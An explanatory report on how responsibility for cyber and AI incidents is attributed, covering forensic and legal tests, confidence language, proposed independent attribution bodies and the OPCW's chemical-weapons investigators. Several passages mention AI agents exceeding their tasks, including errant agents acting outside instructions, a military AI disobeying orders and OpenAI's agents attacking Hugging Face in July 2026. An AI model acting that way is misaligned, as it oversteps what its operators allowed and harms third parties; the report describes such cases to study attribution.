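# Shared, independent and joint attribution of cyber and AI incidents

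## What attribution involves and how it can be shared

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out a cyber or AI incident and who is responsible for it. Suppose a power company finds an intruder in the computers that control its substations. The obvious suspect is a neighbouring rival state, but the intruder could also be a criminal gang seeking a ransom, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) that has gone beyond the task its owner gave it. The government may have only hours to decide whether it faces a hostile act, a crime or a malfunction.

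If the incident crosses a border, the finding has to convince allies, neutral states and perhaps the suspect, as well as the victim's government. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or tried many ways of attributing together, from joint statements by allies to an international body of investigators. Most of this work aims to expose a guilty state, which leaves open whether any of these arrangements could quickly establish that no state was involved.

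### Machines, actors and states

Attributing an incident involves three questions. The technical question is which machines and tools the intruder used. The actor question is which person, group or system put them to use. The legal question is which state, if any, is responsible for the act under international law.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next, as an invented case in Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) shows. A US Defense Department computer in San Francisco is attacked from a machine in Arkansas, whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about it. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, took over her machine from a computer in Greece. The group's boss recently had dinner with Ivan, an old friend in the Russian security service, who complained about the San Francisco facility but did not mention hacking. The attack can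 be traced to the computer in Greece and to George, but whether Greece, China, Russia, the gang or George alone is to blame depends on how one defines "responsible", which forensic data cannot settle.

Even the first step is slow. Investigators find a network address in the victim's logs, ask the internet provider which subscriber had that address at the time, and hope the provider still has the record. With a warrant, they can then search the subscriber's computer for the next link in the chain. If the computer is in another country, they need that country's help or have to hack into the computer.

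Investigators gather indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion such as network addresses and file fingerprints. Other defenders can look for these in their own systems. Investigators compare the traces with the habits of known groups, as Kuehn (2023) describes in a paper for the think tank ORF America. Intruders reuse code, sometimes including its mistakes. The malware in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank contained the misspelling "fandation" for "foundation", and finding it in another attack would suggest the same intruders.

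Intruders can also plant such clues. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND Corporation study that Microsoft paid for, describes a Russian-speaking group that scattered Arabic strings and Hindi characters through its tools and used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer. In April 2015 attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and filled its social media accounts with Islamic State propaganda. Nearly everyone blamed Islamic State, but by June the security firm FireEye had traced the attack to a hacking group with links to the Russian government.

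Motive can also mislead. It pointed to Islamic State in the TV5Monde case, and to ordinary thieves in Bangladesh, where investigators later found links to North Korea. A government may also be tempted to name a rival early because the rival has a motive. Davis and colleagues note that after the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the country's security service publicly blamed Russia before the energy ministry had set up its commission of inquiry. The accusation may well have been right, but outsiders could not tell what it was based on.

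Lin adds a step before all of these, which is to find out whether anyone meant harm. A system can malfunction because of a program flaw or a wrong input, and attribution in the usual sense begins only once investigators suspect foul play. AI systems make accidents harder to distinguish from attacks, because an agent can do damage that looks deliberate but that no person intended. There are also more steps between an AI system's act and a responsible human. For AI-initiated operations by states, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and states that proving one does not prove another. With a commercial agent, the developer, the customer who set the task and the compute provider (the company renting out the computers it runs on) may be separate parties in different countries.

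### Being sure and convincing others

Intelligence analysts express uncertainty on two scales that readers easily confuse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, explains them in *Background to “Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections”* (2017). Words such as "likely" express the chance that something happened, while confidence levels describe the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. High confidence generally means good information, or a question that allows a solid judgment, but the judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means plausible and credibly sourced information without enough corroboration, and low confidence means fragmentary or doubtful information. An analyst can therefore judge that a state was likely involved but have low confidence in that judgment.

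Agencies with access to much the same intelligence can reach the same judgment with different levels of confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that Russia's government had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, the first two with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. Confidence terms are even less consistent outside government. The security company Sophos's *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts the US scale to the company's own kind of reporting, but Davis and colleagues found no common measure across the investigations they reviewed. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a survey by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official accusations mention evidence or a level of likelihood.

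Governments stay silent mainly to protect sources and methods, the secret means by which their intelligence services learn things. When North Korea was the suspect in the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, part of the US case reportedly came from monitoring tools that American agencies had already hidden in networks an adversary might use. Publishing that material would have shown North Korea where to look for them. The government therefore published only the weaker part of its evidence, and outside experts who saw only that part argued that a disgruntled Sony employee was the more likely culprit. Lin quotes the lawyer Jack Goldsmith's point that a problem solved "in the basement of Ft. Meade", the NSA's headquarters, is not solved for the public. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice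 between leaving doubt about the culprit and giving away classified sources.

Courts do not always require direct proof. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accepted that a victim state often cannot obtain direct proof from territory another state controls, and allowed it to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence that leads to a single conclusion. This mainly helps governments that can show the facts they rely on, and does little for a government whose best evidence is secret.

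### When a state answers for an incident

The legal test comes from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's panel of legal experts. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) treats the articles on attribution as customary law and applies them to cyber operations. The four lawyers who wrote it, two from Chinese universities and two from European ones, give only their own views. They note that whether cyberspace has special attribution rules remains contested.

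An act is legally attributable to a state mainly by two routes. The first covers state organs, such as a military cyber command or an intelligence agency. A state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders, so if an officer uses official equipment to disable a foreign power grid without permission, the act is still the state's. The state does not answer for the same officer breaking into a bank for private gain. The second route covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required "effective control", which must extend to the conduct in question. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, for the view that an operation's origin in government computers is usually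 not enough evidence by itself to attribute it to the state.

These rules are hard to apply to AI agents because, as Chen and colleagues observe, systems that act with little human intervention obscure the human agency the law requires. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adopts one solution, treating a commander's documented decision to deploy the system as the act that makes the state responsible. The rule would still not cover a private company's agent unless a state had instructed the company or controlled the operation.

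Legal attribution matters in practice because an injured state may take countermeasures, meaning steps that would otherwise break its obligations, only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. It must normally call on that state to comply first, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Publicly accusing a state does not create a right to take countermeasures against it. A government that retaliates against the wrong state cannot justify its actions as countermeasures and may itself have committed a wrongful act.

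Even when an attack is not its own, a state has a separate duty, called due diligence and also drawn from the Corfu Channel case, not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of others. States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a survey by NATO's cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, lists France, Germany, Japan and Australia among those that treat it as an obligation, while Israel, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as a voluntary norm. The New Zealand government calls the point unsettled. The African Union accepts the duty but adds that nobody may presume a state knows about an attack merely because it controls the territory.

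Austria gives an example similar to the power company's case. Criminals in state A encrypt the files of state B's foreign ministry and demand a ransom. B can trace the attack to A's territory but cannot attribute it to A's government. B notifies A, which refuses to investigate. In Austria's view, A has then breached a duty of its own, regardless of who wrote the malware. A cautious government can use this argument to ask a rival to investigate and stop an attack without first accusing the rival of ordering it.

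### Four ways of sharing

Proposals for attributing together often treat four different acts as one. They differ in what changes hands and in who decides.

Sharing evidence means passing on logs, malware samples or other material so that the recipient can test the finding. The two sides need not agree on a culprit or be on good terms. Indicators of compromise are the easiest evidence to share because they help the recipient defend itself and can often circulate without revealing how an intelligence service works.

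Sharing a judgment means passing on the conclusion, and perhaps the confidence level, without the evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis, a US envoy offered to show French President Charles de Gaulle the spy photographs of Soviet missiles. De Gaulle declined, saying the American president's word was enough. Lin doubts that anyone would get that answer today, after the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons.

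Delegating the judgment means giving it to a body that neither the victim's government nor the accused controls, such as the organisation without state members that Davis and colleagues propose. This form of sharing requires the largest concession from governments. Australia, for example, says in a position reproduced by CCDCOE that it attributes unlawful cyber activity "in its sole discretion", after consulting partners. An independent body would also still need evidence, and it would have none without access to logs or machines.

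In a coordinated announcement, several governments name the same culprit together or in matching statements. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung finds that states do this increasingly often, and Derian-Toth and colleagues find it is most common among allies that already share intelligence. Such an announcement is a joint attribution, but readers cannot count each government as an independent confirmation, because some may have relied on another's conclusion instead of examining the evidence themselves.

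Rivals could plausibly exchange some evidence about a criminal group or a runaway AI agent that threatens both, but they are very unlikely to jointly announce that one of them is guilty.

### Recognition time

A no-state incident is one that no government ordered, sponsored or carried out. The cause may be criminals, an accident or an AI system acting outside its instructions, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. A military's own AI system that disobeyed its orders would be a borderline case, since a court might well hold that the state carried out the act by deploying the system.

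Four marks on a timeline show how fast any incident became clear:

1. Start: the intrusion or malfunction begins.
2. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong.
3. Kind of actor known: those who must respond know whether they face a state, criminals, an accident or an errant AI system.
4. Actor named publicly: a government, firm or other body openly says whom it holds responsible.

Recognition time runs from the first mark to the third, and a confident but mistaken explanation does not end it. At TV5Monde the damage was obvious the same day, but the public explanation was wrong for about two months. In the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the US Democratic Party's governing body, the early marks were far apart. Russian intelligence entered the network in July 2015, according to ODNI, and the security firm CrowdStrike named Russia in June 2016. The US government did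 the same on 7 October, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that its statement offered no evidence.

Outsiders can usually date the fourth mark but can only put a limit on the date of the third. Governments may know who was responsible and stay quiet, because an accusation brings demands for proof and retaliation. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2021) treat the decision to go public as a separate process with its own trade-offs. Two years after the discovery that intruders had taken 21.5 million US government personnel records, the US government had still not officially named China, the suspect in nearly every press account.

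Lin writes that full attribution with high confidence commonly takes weeks or months, and that doing it promptly is the hard part. Recognition requires less because it doesn't need a name. A power company's government could be much less alarmed once it learned that the intruder was a known ransomware gang, even if no member had been identified. But investigators may identify the gang without learning whether it has links to a state. ODNI describes attribution as a series of judgments, including who the likely perpetrator was, what the motive might have been and whether a foreign government ordered or led the operation. In George's case, investigators could settle the first of these and still need months to rule out Ivan.

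## Proposals for an independent international attribution body

Between 2014 and 2020, think tanks, university researchers, lawyers and Microsoft proposed permanent international bodies that would establish who was behind major cyberattacks. They hoped that other governments and the public would trust such a body more than they trust a government accusing its rival. None of the proposals led to a working body. Some required governments to give up control over their accusations, while others required competing companies to pay for the work and share their evidence.

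### The designs

The earliest of these proposals came out of a NATO workshop in Stockholm in March 2014. In *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a report for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Healey, Mallery and colleagues proposed a council of states that would attribute illegal cyber campaigns and settle the resulting disputes. *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, a 2018 review of such plans by Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues, explains that the council would handle only attacks serious enough to count as armed conflict under international law. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank and the hack of the DNC would probably both have fallen below that threshold. The council's findings would lead to enforcement. Companies would supply data and expertise, but states would run the council.

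Microsoft's first proposal, in 2016, was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2017 the company made attribution part of a Digital Geneva Convention, a proposed treaty to protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. Smith (2017), Microsoft's president, called for the body to be a public-private group that drew on governments as well as technology companies. Microsoft's policy paper *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* instead describes a non-governmental organisation made up mainly of forensic experts. The organisation could consult government experts, but governments could not veto its reports.

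The nuclear comparison fits badly. In *Trust and Attribution in Cyberspace*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Droz and Stauffacher (2018) point out that a nuclear programme needs factories and gives off radiation, whereas a handful of people in a room can launch a sizeable cyberattack. Nuclear inspectors also mostly check what a known government has declared, while an attribution body would start from the damage and look for an unknown culprit. Grindal and colleagues add that member states fund the IAEA, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on private companies for much of its data and skill.

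In a study for RAND, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium that would exclude governments from membership. It would have 20 to 40 expert members from technology companies, universities and research organisations. The possible members they list include CrowdStrike and Microsoft from the United States, Kaspersky from Russia, and Huawei and ZTE from China.

Also in 2017, Collins, Evans and colleagues, a student team at the University of Washington, proposed in *Cyberattack Attribution* a body that companies would run and fund. The team first studied 23 organisations and investigations. They wanted companies from many industries as members, such as the bank Goldman Sachs, the electronics maker Samsung, the Russian bank Sberbank and the clothing chain Zara. Company representatives would choose the cases and appoint the investigators, and a separate committee of academics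 and private researchers would review each report. Publishing a judgment would require a supermajority of the representatives, so a minority of companies with business in the accused country could block it.

ICT4Peace preferred a network to a single organisation. Its members would analyse an attack separately, following common guidelines, and then submit their results to peer review. Droz and Stauffacher credit the idea of a university network to Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab research group in Toronto. They widened it to include governments, companies and civil society. Grindal and colleagues at the Internet Governance Project, a research group with ties to Georgia Tech, also asked whether a loose network could attribute attacks, but left its design to later research. A network could start small and would have no head office for a government to pressure, but no member would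 be obliged to take an urgent case.

According to Grindal and colleagues, a Russian think tank proposed an international cyber court in 2018 that would hear only conflicts between governments.

The table compares the four designs that companies or mixed groups would run. None of the four would punish anyone.

| | Microsoft | Davis and colleagues (RAND) | Collins and colleagues (Washington) | Droz and Stauffacher (ICT4Peace) |
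|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mainly forensic experts, with technology companies as the base | Experts from companies, universities and research organisations | Companies from many industries, with outside reviewers | Governments, companies, civil society and universities |
| Who starts a case | Left open; major attacks only | The victim, but the consortium may decline | Company representatives, by a two-thirds vote | Left open |
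| Evidence | Companies' data, under sharing agreements | The victim's systems, plus whatever others volunteer | Member companies' data, anonymous tips and extracts from government intelligence | Each member's own analysis; use of confidential material left open |
| Standard of proof | None stated | A confidence level for each finding | Lower than in criminal law | Beyond reasonable doubt, as an aim |
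| What it publishes | Data and findings | Every finding, with technical details and any dissent | The report and all the evidence behind it | Analyses that others can repeat |

The proposed standards of proof are vague. Collins and colleagues ask for a coherent account that combines technical and geopolitical evidence, without saying how strong the evidence must be. Droz and Stauffacher want proof beyond reasonable doubt, but concede that this is still hard to achieve in cyberspace. RAND would publish whatever the evidence supports and state the level of confidence, which at least allows for an uncertain answer.

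Lawyers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem later took up the question. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *The Prospects for an International Attribution Mechanism for Cyber Operations* describes a project based on the hypothesis that credible attribution would help states respond to attacks lawfully and with political legitimacy. Ronen's *Some Evidentiary Dimensions of Attributing Unlawful Cyber Operations to States* (2020), part of the same project, examines what evidence such a mechanism should require. The project envisaged legal as well as technical expertise, whereas RAND's consortium was mainly meant to give an accurate account of what happened, not to prepare evidence for a court.

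The designs also differ in how well they suit incidents with no state behind them. Microsoft's body would take only suspected state-backed attacks, and the Washington investigators' core task would be to determine a state's responsibility and motive, so someone would have to suspect a state before either body began work. RAND's consortium could take any major incident, including one that looked criminal or was hard to explain from the start.

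### How RAND's consortium would handle a case

If the power company with an intruder in its substation computers turned to the consortium, the procedure Davis and colleagues set out would run roughly as follows.

1. The company requests an investigation. Only a victim may do this, but the consortium decides who counts as one. After an attack on a power grid, the victim could be the control centre, the government, the customers who lost power or the makers of the software that the intruder exploited.
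2. The members decide whether to take the case. They weigh the harm done against their own money, time and skills. A minority of members could be enough to accept a case, just as four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear one.
3. The company gives the investigators access to its logs and networks under a confidentiality agreement. Network operators, security researchers and governments may volunteer more evidence.
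4. A small team, often of fewer than ten people, takes the lead on the forensic work. Members analyse the evidence separately, so that companies need not reveal their methods to one another. They give less weight to traces that an intruder can easily fake, and they compare the intrusion with earlier ones.
5. Other members try to find faults in the draft finding. The consortium then seeks a consensus and, if it fails to reach one, records majority and minority opinions. A member may withhold comment or withdraw from the case.
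6. The consortium assigns a confidence level, or declares that it cannot reach an answer without government intelligence.
7. It tells the parties concerned what it has found and gives them a set period to offer criticism, new evidence or another explanation.
8. It publishes the finding with its reasoning and technical details. It may also rate how severe and how sophisticated the attack was, but it recommends no punishment.

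Davis and colleagues set no time limit for these steps. Separate analyses, internal criticism and a period for replies should make the finding more reliable, but they all delay it. The investigators might realise during the fourth step that the intruder was a criminal gang, but the procedure does not provide for announcing this early. A government that had only hours to decide how to respond would have to act before the consortium published anything.

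The procedure would be harder to follow if the intruder were an AI agent. The victim's logs would record what the agent did on the network, but the agent's developer or compute provider might hold the records of what its owner told it to do. The consortium could only ask them for help, because neither is the victim.

RAND wanted a standing organisation, despite the cost, because investigators who have followed a group of attackers for years can recognise its work in a new case. International teams formed after a single disaster usually dissolve once they have reported, and much of what they learned is lost.

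### Why RAND excluded governments

Davis and colleagues give three reasons for keeping governments out of the body. Governments often base accusations on secret intelligence, which outsiders cannot judge. They also accuse others for political purposes, and as members they would try to shape findings to suit their interests. Finally, they would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Leaving governments out would also spare the founders from waiting for the major cyber powers to agree on a design, which might take many years or never happen.

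Excluding governments does not remove their influence. Davis and colleagues report that critics had accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks. They also note that the CIA's investment fund had helped finance FireEye, whose chief executive had expressed reservations about publicising US-backed operations. They propose a membership diverse enough that no country's companies can control the result. Such a membership has been harder to arrange since 2024, when the US government banned sales of Kaspersky's software. American security companies would now find it awkward to share victims' data with Kaspersky.

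Grindal and colleagues object that RAND does not explain how a body without governments would help an attacked state. Part of the answer is that the procedure lets a government bring a case as a victim and hand over its logs without becoming a member. But the government would have no say in a finding that might commit it to a confrontation with another state, so governments that want a say would have little reason to bring a case.

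### Why the proposals stalled

An independent body would lack secret intelligence, which is the weakness that RAND's study concedes most openly. An intercepted message or an informant may be the only proof of who ordered an attack. Davis and colleagues reply that investigators often manage without such sources, and cite the DNC and Sony hacks and a 2013 case in which the security firm Mandiant traced thefts from at least 141 organisations to a Chinese military unit. The Sony case only partly supports them, because a coalition of security companies linked that attack to a hacking group known as Lazarus but did not say that North Korea's government was behind it. An independent body would probably identify a known group more often than it could show who directed the group.

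Collins and colleagues suggest that governments could safely share some intelligence with the attribution body by using a "tearline". US agencies sometimes put one in a report to separate the most sensitive details from a version that they can share more widely. The body would receive only the shareable version, and Collins and colleagues admit that the decisive facts may be in the other part. Under their plan, the body would also publish all the evidence behind a finding but keep confidential which government supplied an extract. Readers would then have to trust a source they could not identify, which is much the same problem the body was supposed to solve.

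A private body also could not force anyone to cooperate. A reader commenting on the Internet Governance Project's 2017 review of the RAND study argued that attribution needs subpoenas to obtain evidence from unwilling parties and penalties to deter false answers. RAND's proposal relies on the victim's consent, which works well for the victim's own machines. But the trail usually leads to other people's computers, and their owners and internet providers can refuse to help.

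Shany and Schmitt (2020) conclude in *An international attribution mechanism for hostile cyber operations* that states with significant cyber capabilities had little interest in an international attribution body. Those states seemed to believe that their own technology, alliances, sanctions and offensive tools were enough to deter attackers and hold them to account. Even victim states often avoid legal language when they accuse another government, which keeps their options open.

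Other statements and proposals from the period also left attribution to individual states. When the G7 group of leading economies issued a declaration on state behaviour in cyberspace in April 2017, Smith complained that its passage on attribution focused on states' ability to decide for themselves. In the United States, the NSA's general counsel suggested concentrating attribution in a single national agency, and a 2018 bill in Congress would have given the decision to the president.

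Supporters of an independent body answered that governments would gain from it. Microsoft argued that a trusted finding would give them a legitimate basis for acting against the culprit. Countries that cannot investigate major attacks themselves would gain the most, but they also have the least money and evidence to contribute. Stronger powers could contribute more, but Grindal and colleagues asked whether a country would finance an organisation whose job is to root out that country's own espionage.

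Governments' reluctance explains why no council of states or cyber court appeared. Companies, however, could have founded RAND's consortium or the Washington body without any government's permission, so these private designs more likely stalled because the companies did not want to found them.

Companies often prefer to keep attacks quiet. Collins and colleagues note that some would rather absorb the loss than reveal a weakness, because disclosure can lead to lawsuits, lower their share price and help competitors. To address this, the proposers suggest confidentiality agreements, and RAND would allow only the victim to start an investigation. This rule protects the victim, but it also lets an embarrassed company block an inquiry into an attack that threatens many others. If the company does come forward, RAND wants the finding published whatever the result.

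Privacy law could stop even a willing company from sharing, because logs and emails contain personal information that it may not be allowed to send abroad. Collins and colleagues would restrict sharing to technical data about the attack, such as port numbers, and have software do most of the sorting. This data should be enough to compare intrusions, but it would be less useful when the evidence is in the emails themselves, such as when an intruder got in by deceiving an employee.

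Another reason for security companies to hold back is that they sell this kind of knowledge. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 incidents from 2016 to early 2018 that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had listed as state-sponsored. Private actors, including news media, had publicly attributed 48 of them without a government. Governments alone had attributed 15, both had attributed seven, and 12 had no public attribution. The list covers only incidents where someone already suspected a state, so it probably overstates how often attacks in general are attributed. But it shows that private investigators were already publishing findings and getting the publicity themselves. Grindal and colleagues assume that the best investigators would want payment to join a common body.

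Collins and colleagues hoped that access to other members' data would be enough to persuade security companies to contribute their own. The companies would share only raw data and keep their analyses private. The model was the Egmont Group, through which 152 government financial intelligence units exchange information about money laundering and terrorist financing. The comparison is weak because many of those units receive reports that banks must file by law, while the attribution body would depend on voluntary contributions. A better precedent is the investigation of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Kaspersky and its American competitor Symantec shared evidence after promising to keep each other's data private. However, that cooperation concerned a single high-profile case and created no permanent organisation.

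Funding was a related difficulty. Collins and colleagues estimated that their body would cost nearly $40 million in its first year and $30 million in each later year, and they wanted compulsory contributions from member companies. They also held up Greenpeace as a model of independence because it refuses money from governments and corporations, but a body funded entirely by corporations could hardly claim the same kind of independence.

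RAND considered funding the body through technology and telecommunications companies, but worried that the richest members would appear to be in charge. Its other option was to start with charitable donations and later seek money from an organisation such as the UN. Governments would then be funding a body whose design excluded them as members.

Microsoft's prominence made these doubts worse. In *The Digital Geneva Convention*, Jeutner (2019) objects to the company's comparison of technology firms with the Red Cross, because the firms are profit-making and not neutral. Microsoft also sells software that attackers exploit, so a body it funded might have to decide how far Microsoft's own mistakes contributed to an attack. There is less reason to think the company dictated the RAND study it paid for. The study rejected government membership while Smith was still calling for it, and the Internet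 Governance Project judged the study relatively independent.

Fear of retaliation may also have discouraged companies, though the evidence is indirect. Collins and colleagues write that Google gave up billions of dollars in potential revenue when it left the Chinese market after a hacking campaign known as Operation Aurora. They take this as a sign that companies value their reputation above a market. Other companies could easily conclude instead that a dispute with a powerful government is very expensive. RAND's rule that members may withdraw from a case would offer some protection. Another reader of the Internet Governance Project's review proposed a Swiss association with legal immunity like that of the Red Cross. Immunity would help against lawsuits but could not stop a government from excluding a member's products.

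Jeutner also argues that Microsoft overlooked existing international legal mechanisms and wrongly portrayed cyberspace as unregulated. The law described in the previous section does cover many of these attacks. But the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it does not send forensic teams to examine a victim's computers. A stronger argument against a new body is that security companies and allied governments already attribute many attacks. Davis and colleagues answer that these investigators follow no common method and use different names for the same attackers. For example, FireEye calls one Russian group APT28, CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear and Kaspersky calls it Sofacy. Common names and standards would help, but companies could adopt them without a new body to attribute attacks.

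### What came afterwards

Microsoft's campaign did lead to other arrangements. In April 2018 it and 33 other technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising to protect customers everywhere and not to help governments attack innocent people and businesses. In 2019 the CyberPeace Institute opened in Geneva with support from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation. Its remit is to help vulnerable victims such as aid groups, analyse attacks and the harm they cause, and promote responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Its analysis of attacks overlaps with the investigative work Microsoft had proposed, but victims cannot bring it a case and receive a verdict on which state was responsible.

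The United States tried independent review at the national level. Grindal and colleagues had described proposals for a safety board that would study the causes of cyber incidents, much as air-crash investigators do, without formally attributing them. In 2022 the US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry. Its 2023 report covered a case with no state involvement, the attacks by Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The report was useful for preventing similar attacks, but it came more than a year after the best-known Lapsus$ attacks, too late to help anyone recognise what kind of actor was responsible.

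In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had succeeded because of avoidable errors by the company. An attribution body that relied on Microsoft's money would have struggled to publish that finding, or to convince outsiders if it had cleared the company. The board itself depended on the US government, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies.

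## The chemical weapons investigators empowered to name a culprit

Governments have given an international body the power to name a culprit for one kind of attack. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. Since 2018 its staff have been responsible for identifying who used them in Syria. Microsoft and RAND looked to international bodies of this kind when they designed their own, but the OPCW got its power in circumstances that would be hard to repeat for cyberattacks.

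### From a veto to a majority vote

At first the OPCW could say only whether a chemical attack had taken place. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the UN and the OPCW to identify the perpetrators. The mechanism held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed Islamic State for attacks at Marea in 2015 and Um-Housh in 2016.

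The mechanism could continue only if the Security Council renewed its mandate, and any of the five permanent members could block that. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, accepted an extension in 2016. In October and November 2017 it vetoed three resolutions to extend the mandate again. The first veto came two days before the mechanism published its finding on Khan Shaykhun. Russia had also vetoed a tribunal for the downing of flight MH17 two years earlier.

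Supporters of attribution then turned to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the United Kingdom and 11 other countries requested a special session on 29 May 2018, and that more than 64 countries approved the request within weeks. On 27 June the members adopted the British proposal by 82 votes to 24. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), another 26 abstained, all five proposed amendments failed, and Burundi withdrew a rival draft.

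The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. It passed with 77 per cent, but would have failed with 62 per cent if abstentions had counted. Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship. That November, a Russian-backed attempt to curb the new powers failed by 82 votes to 30 (The Moscow Times, 2018).

The majority avoided the veto with the decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), which gave the OPCW's permanent staff, its Technical Secretariat, two powers. They could investigate without the government's consent only in Syria, once the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had found that someone had used, or probably used, a chemical weapon. They could not reopen cases on which the earlier mechanism had reported. In any other country, they could help identify the perpetrators only if the government asked.

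### How the team investigates

The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. The team can name individuals, armed groups or governments, but it is not a court. The OPCW's member states decide whether a country has broken the treaty, and a separate UN body uses the team's evidence to prepare files for criminal prosecutors.

The OPCW (2026) describes the method in the team's fifth report, which covers a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita, a town in central Syria, on 1 October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission had already concluded that a chlorine cylinder was the weapon. The team had to find out who had used it but could not compel anyone to help. For most of the investigation, the Syrian government refused the team entry and did not answer its questions.

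The most important physical evidence was the cylinder, which the Fact-Finding Mission had received in April 2017 and kept on OPCW premises. Investigators keep a chain of custody, a record of who has held each item and when, so others can check whether anyone could have tampered with it. The OPCW's custody began six months after the attack, so investigators needed other evidence to connect the cylinder to the scene.

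Two laboratories from the OPCW's approved list and a forensic institute did further analyses of 12 samples. The chemical work covered corrosion inside the cylinder, its paint and what remained of its brass valve. Outside specialists simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder could have ended up where it lay. None of the outside experts had worked on the case before.

The team also assessed 53 witness statements. It interviewed people who had been in the town, along with spotters, who tracked military aircraft. Some witnesses struggled to remember details after so many years. The team did not approach potential witnesses if it thought contact would endanger them. It checked videos by matching them to known places and examining the data stored in the files.

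The investigators then compared four explanations:

1. Someone had released a real chemical, but had planted a cylinder from an earlier attack to blame one side.
2. Nobody had used a chemical weapon, and the scene consisted of an empty cylinder, fabricated videos and people pretending to be ill.
3. An aircraft had dropped the weapon.
4. Someone had delivered the weapon in another way.

For each explanation, the investigators considered whether commanders had organised the operation or a "rogue" unit had acted alone. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder, injuring 35 people they could name. They also concluded that the helicopter had flown from Hama airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit.

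The team reached this conclusion on "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for international fact-finding bodies. The standard requires enough reliable information, corroborated across different sources, to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a criminal court needs to convict. Because it is a single threshold, readers learn that the evidence passed it but not by how much. RAND's proposed consortium would have attached a confidence level to each finding.

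### Five findings, years late

The team blamed the Syrian air force in four of its five reports and Islamic State in the other.

| Attack | Chemical | Held responsible | Finding published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
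| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The deadliest of these attacks was at Douma, where two cylinders fell on apartment buildings and killed 43 people whom the team identified by name.

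Much of the delay had little to do with forensic work, because the team did not exist until two years after the Ltamenah attacks and could take a case only after the Fact-Finding Mission had finished. The mission finished its work on Kafr Zeita in January 2022, but the team did not start its own investigation until March 2024. The team's investigations have also been slow. Its first report appeared ten months after it began work, and Douma and Kafr Zeita each took about two years. The earlier UN–OPCW mechanism was faster in its best-known case, Khan Shaykhun, where it published its finding less than seven months after the attack.

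The Marea report comes closest to finding that no state was involved. The team established that the shells had come from territory held by Islamic State, as Arab News reported. An international body can therefore clear a government as well as accuse one, although this report came too late to affect anyone's response to the attack.

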